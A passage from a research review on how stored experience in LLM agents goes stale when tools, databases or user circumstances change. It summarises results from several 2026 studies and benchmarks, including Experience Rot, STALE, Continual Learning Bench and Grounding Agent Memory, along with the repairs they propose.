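| An instruction to check the stored result | 91 | 69 |

Reading the documentation works only if it contains the answer. Success fell to 29 per cent when the researchers put the instruction in the general system prompt instead of beside the request. Adding version numbers and a notice that the service had changed raised success only to 50 per cent. This casts some doubt on the advice in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that calls version tracking for stored tool use essential but rarely implemented. Version labels may still help if a program uses them to block outdated records, rather than relying on the agent to act on the labels.

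Checking the result was the only one of these remedies that helped much with incomplete documentation. It also required more calls to the model. Agents that checked made 6.5 calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with 2.9 and 3.1 for agents whose experience was still valid. A service can reduce this work by returning the stored object after every change. This raised success from 45 to 79 per cent, but in most of the remaining failures the agent received a visibly wrong object and did not correct it.

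These services were small and artificial, and each version changed only one detail. But the silent failures were realistic. Xu and colleagues cite a test of five production services, four of which ignored an unknown field without reporting an error.

### When an outdated procedure does no harm

An outdated record does not always mislead an agent. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a procedure for buying the cheapest almonds and rice crackers, which was to find the cheapest item in each category and add the prices. Cao then changed the task, for instance by adding a discount that made two more expensive items cheaper together. In 32 trials, the model never made the mistakes that the old procedure would have caused.

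All the prices and discount rules were in the prompt, so the model could work out the answer without relying on the procedure. In one suspicious result from an earlier pilot, the model chose a $36.80 basket when given either of two stored procedures and the correct $20 basket when given neither. Follow-up trials did not establish a consistent cause. The evidence comes from one small model that answered each question once.

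In some tests, Xu and colleagues' agents could also see the correct field name, yet they often used the old one. They may have done so because they could copy their own earlier successful call word for word, whereas Cao's model had only general instructions. This explanation fits the smaller losses that Xu and colleagues found when agents stored their experience as notes, but neither study tested it directly.

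### Benchmarks and other repairs

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience in six areas. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns change without warning halfway through. Asawa and colleagues observed that leading systems often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

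The study measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a system achieved through experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt had the best result across all six areas, at 25.4 per cent. The same model achieved 18.2 per cent when it kept notes, and a dedicated memory system called ACE achieved 8.6 per cent at the highest cost. Keeping the full history preserves the evidence, as storing raw episodes does, but these totals include other tasks and so don't isolate performance on the changing database.

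Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory*, used the database task to test a safer way of checking memories. After each question, a separate agent called a curator updates the memory. It can query the database to check a record but cannot change any data. In one example, a curator that could not query the database kept advice to use a table that had since been renamed, while the curator that could query it recorded the new name.

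With GPT-5.4, agents answered 39 per cent of questions correctly without memory, 61 per cent with their full history, 70 per cent with ordinary memory and 73 per cent with the querying curator. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, with a margin of error of 16 points on one and 5 on the other. Querying also improved results when the database did not change, so its benefit was not limited to outdated records. Suresh and colleagues report lower costs for the agent answering the questions, but their figures exclude the curator's work.

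Memory helped here despite the change, whereas outdated experience did harm in *Experience Rot*. Only half the questions came after the change, and much of what the agent had learned still applied. A query that uses a table's old name also normally returns an error, so the agent finds out that its record is wrong.

For personal assistants, the evidence of change may be a passing remark from the user. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes, although the user never said that the commute had changed. Across 400 scenarios of this kind, the best model answered 55.2 per cent of questions correctly. Systems often retrieved the newer remark but did not act on it, so *STALE* proposes revising related memories as soon as the new remark arrives.

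Checking memories against one another catches contradictions but can miss changes in the environment. In *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), an agent writes its knowledge as code and makes sure that every stored procedure still runs with its current model of the environment. If the environment changes and the model does not, an outdated procedure will still run with that model and pass the check.

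*TEPA* (2026) presents a method that revokes an old record when newer feedback contradicts it, and tests the method on cases where a once-correct answer becomes wrong. The agent doesn't have to repeat actions just to test a record. But the method needs newer feedback about the same question, so an outdated warning that keeps the agent from acting would presumably stay in memory.
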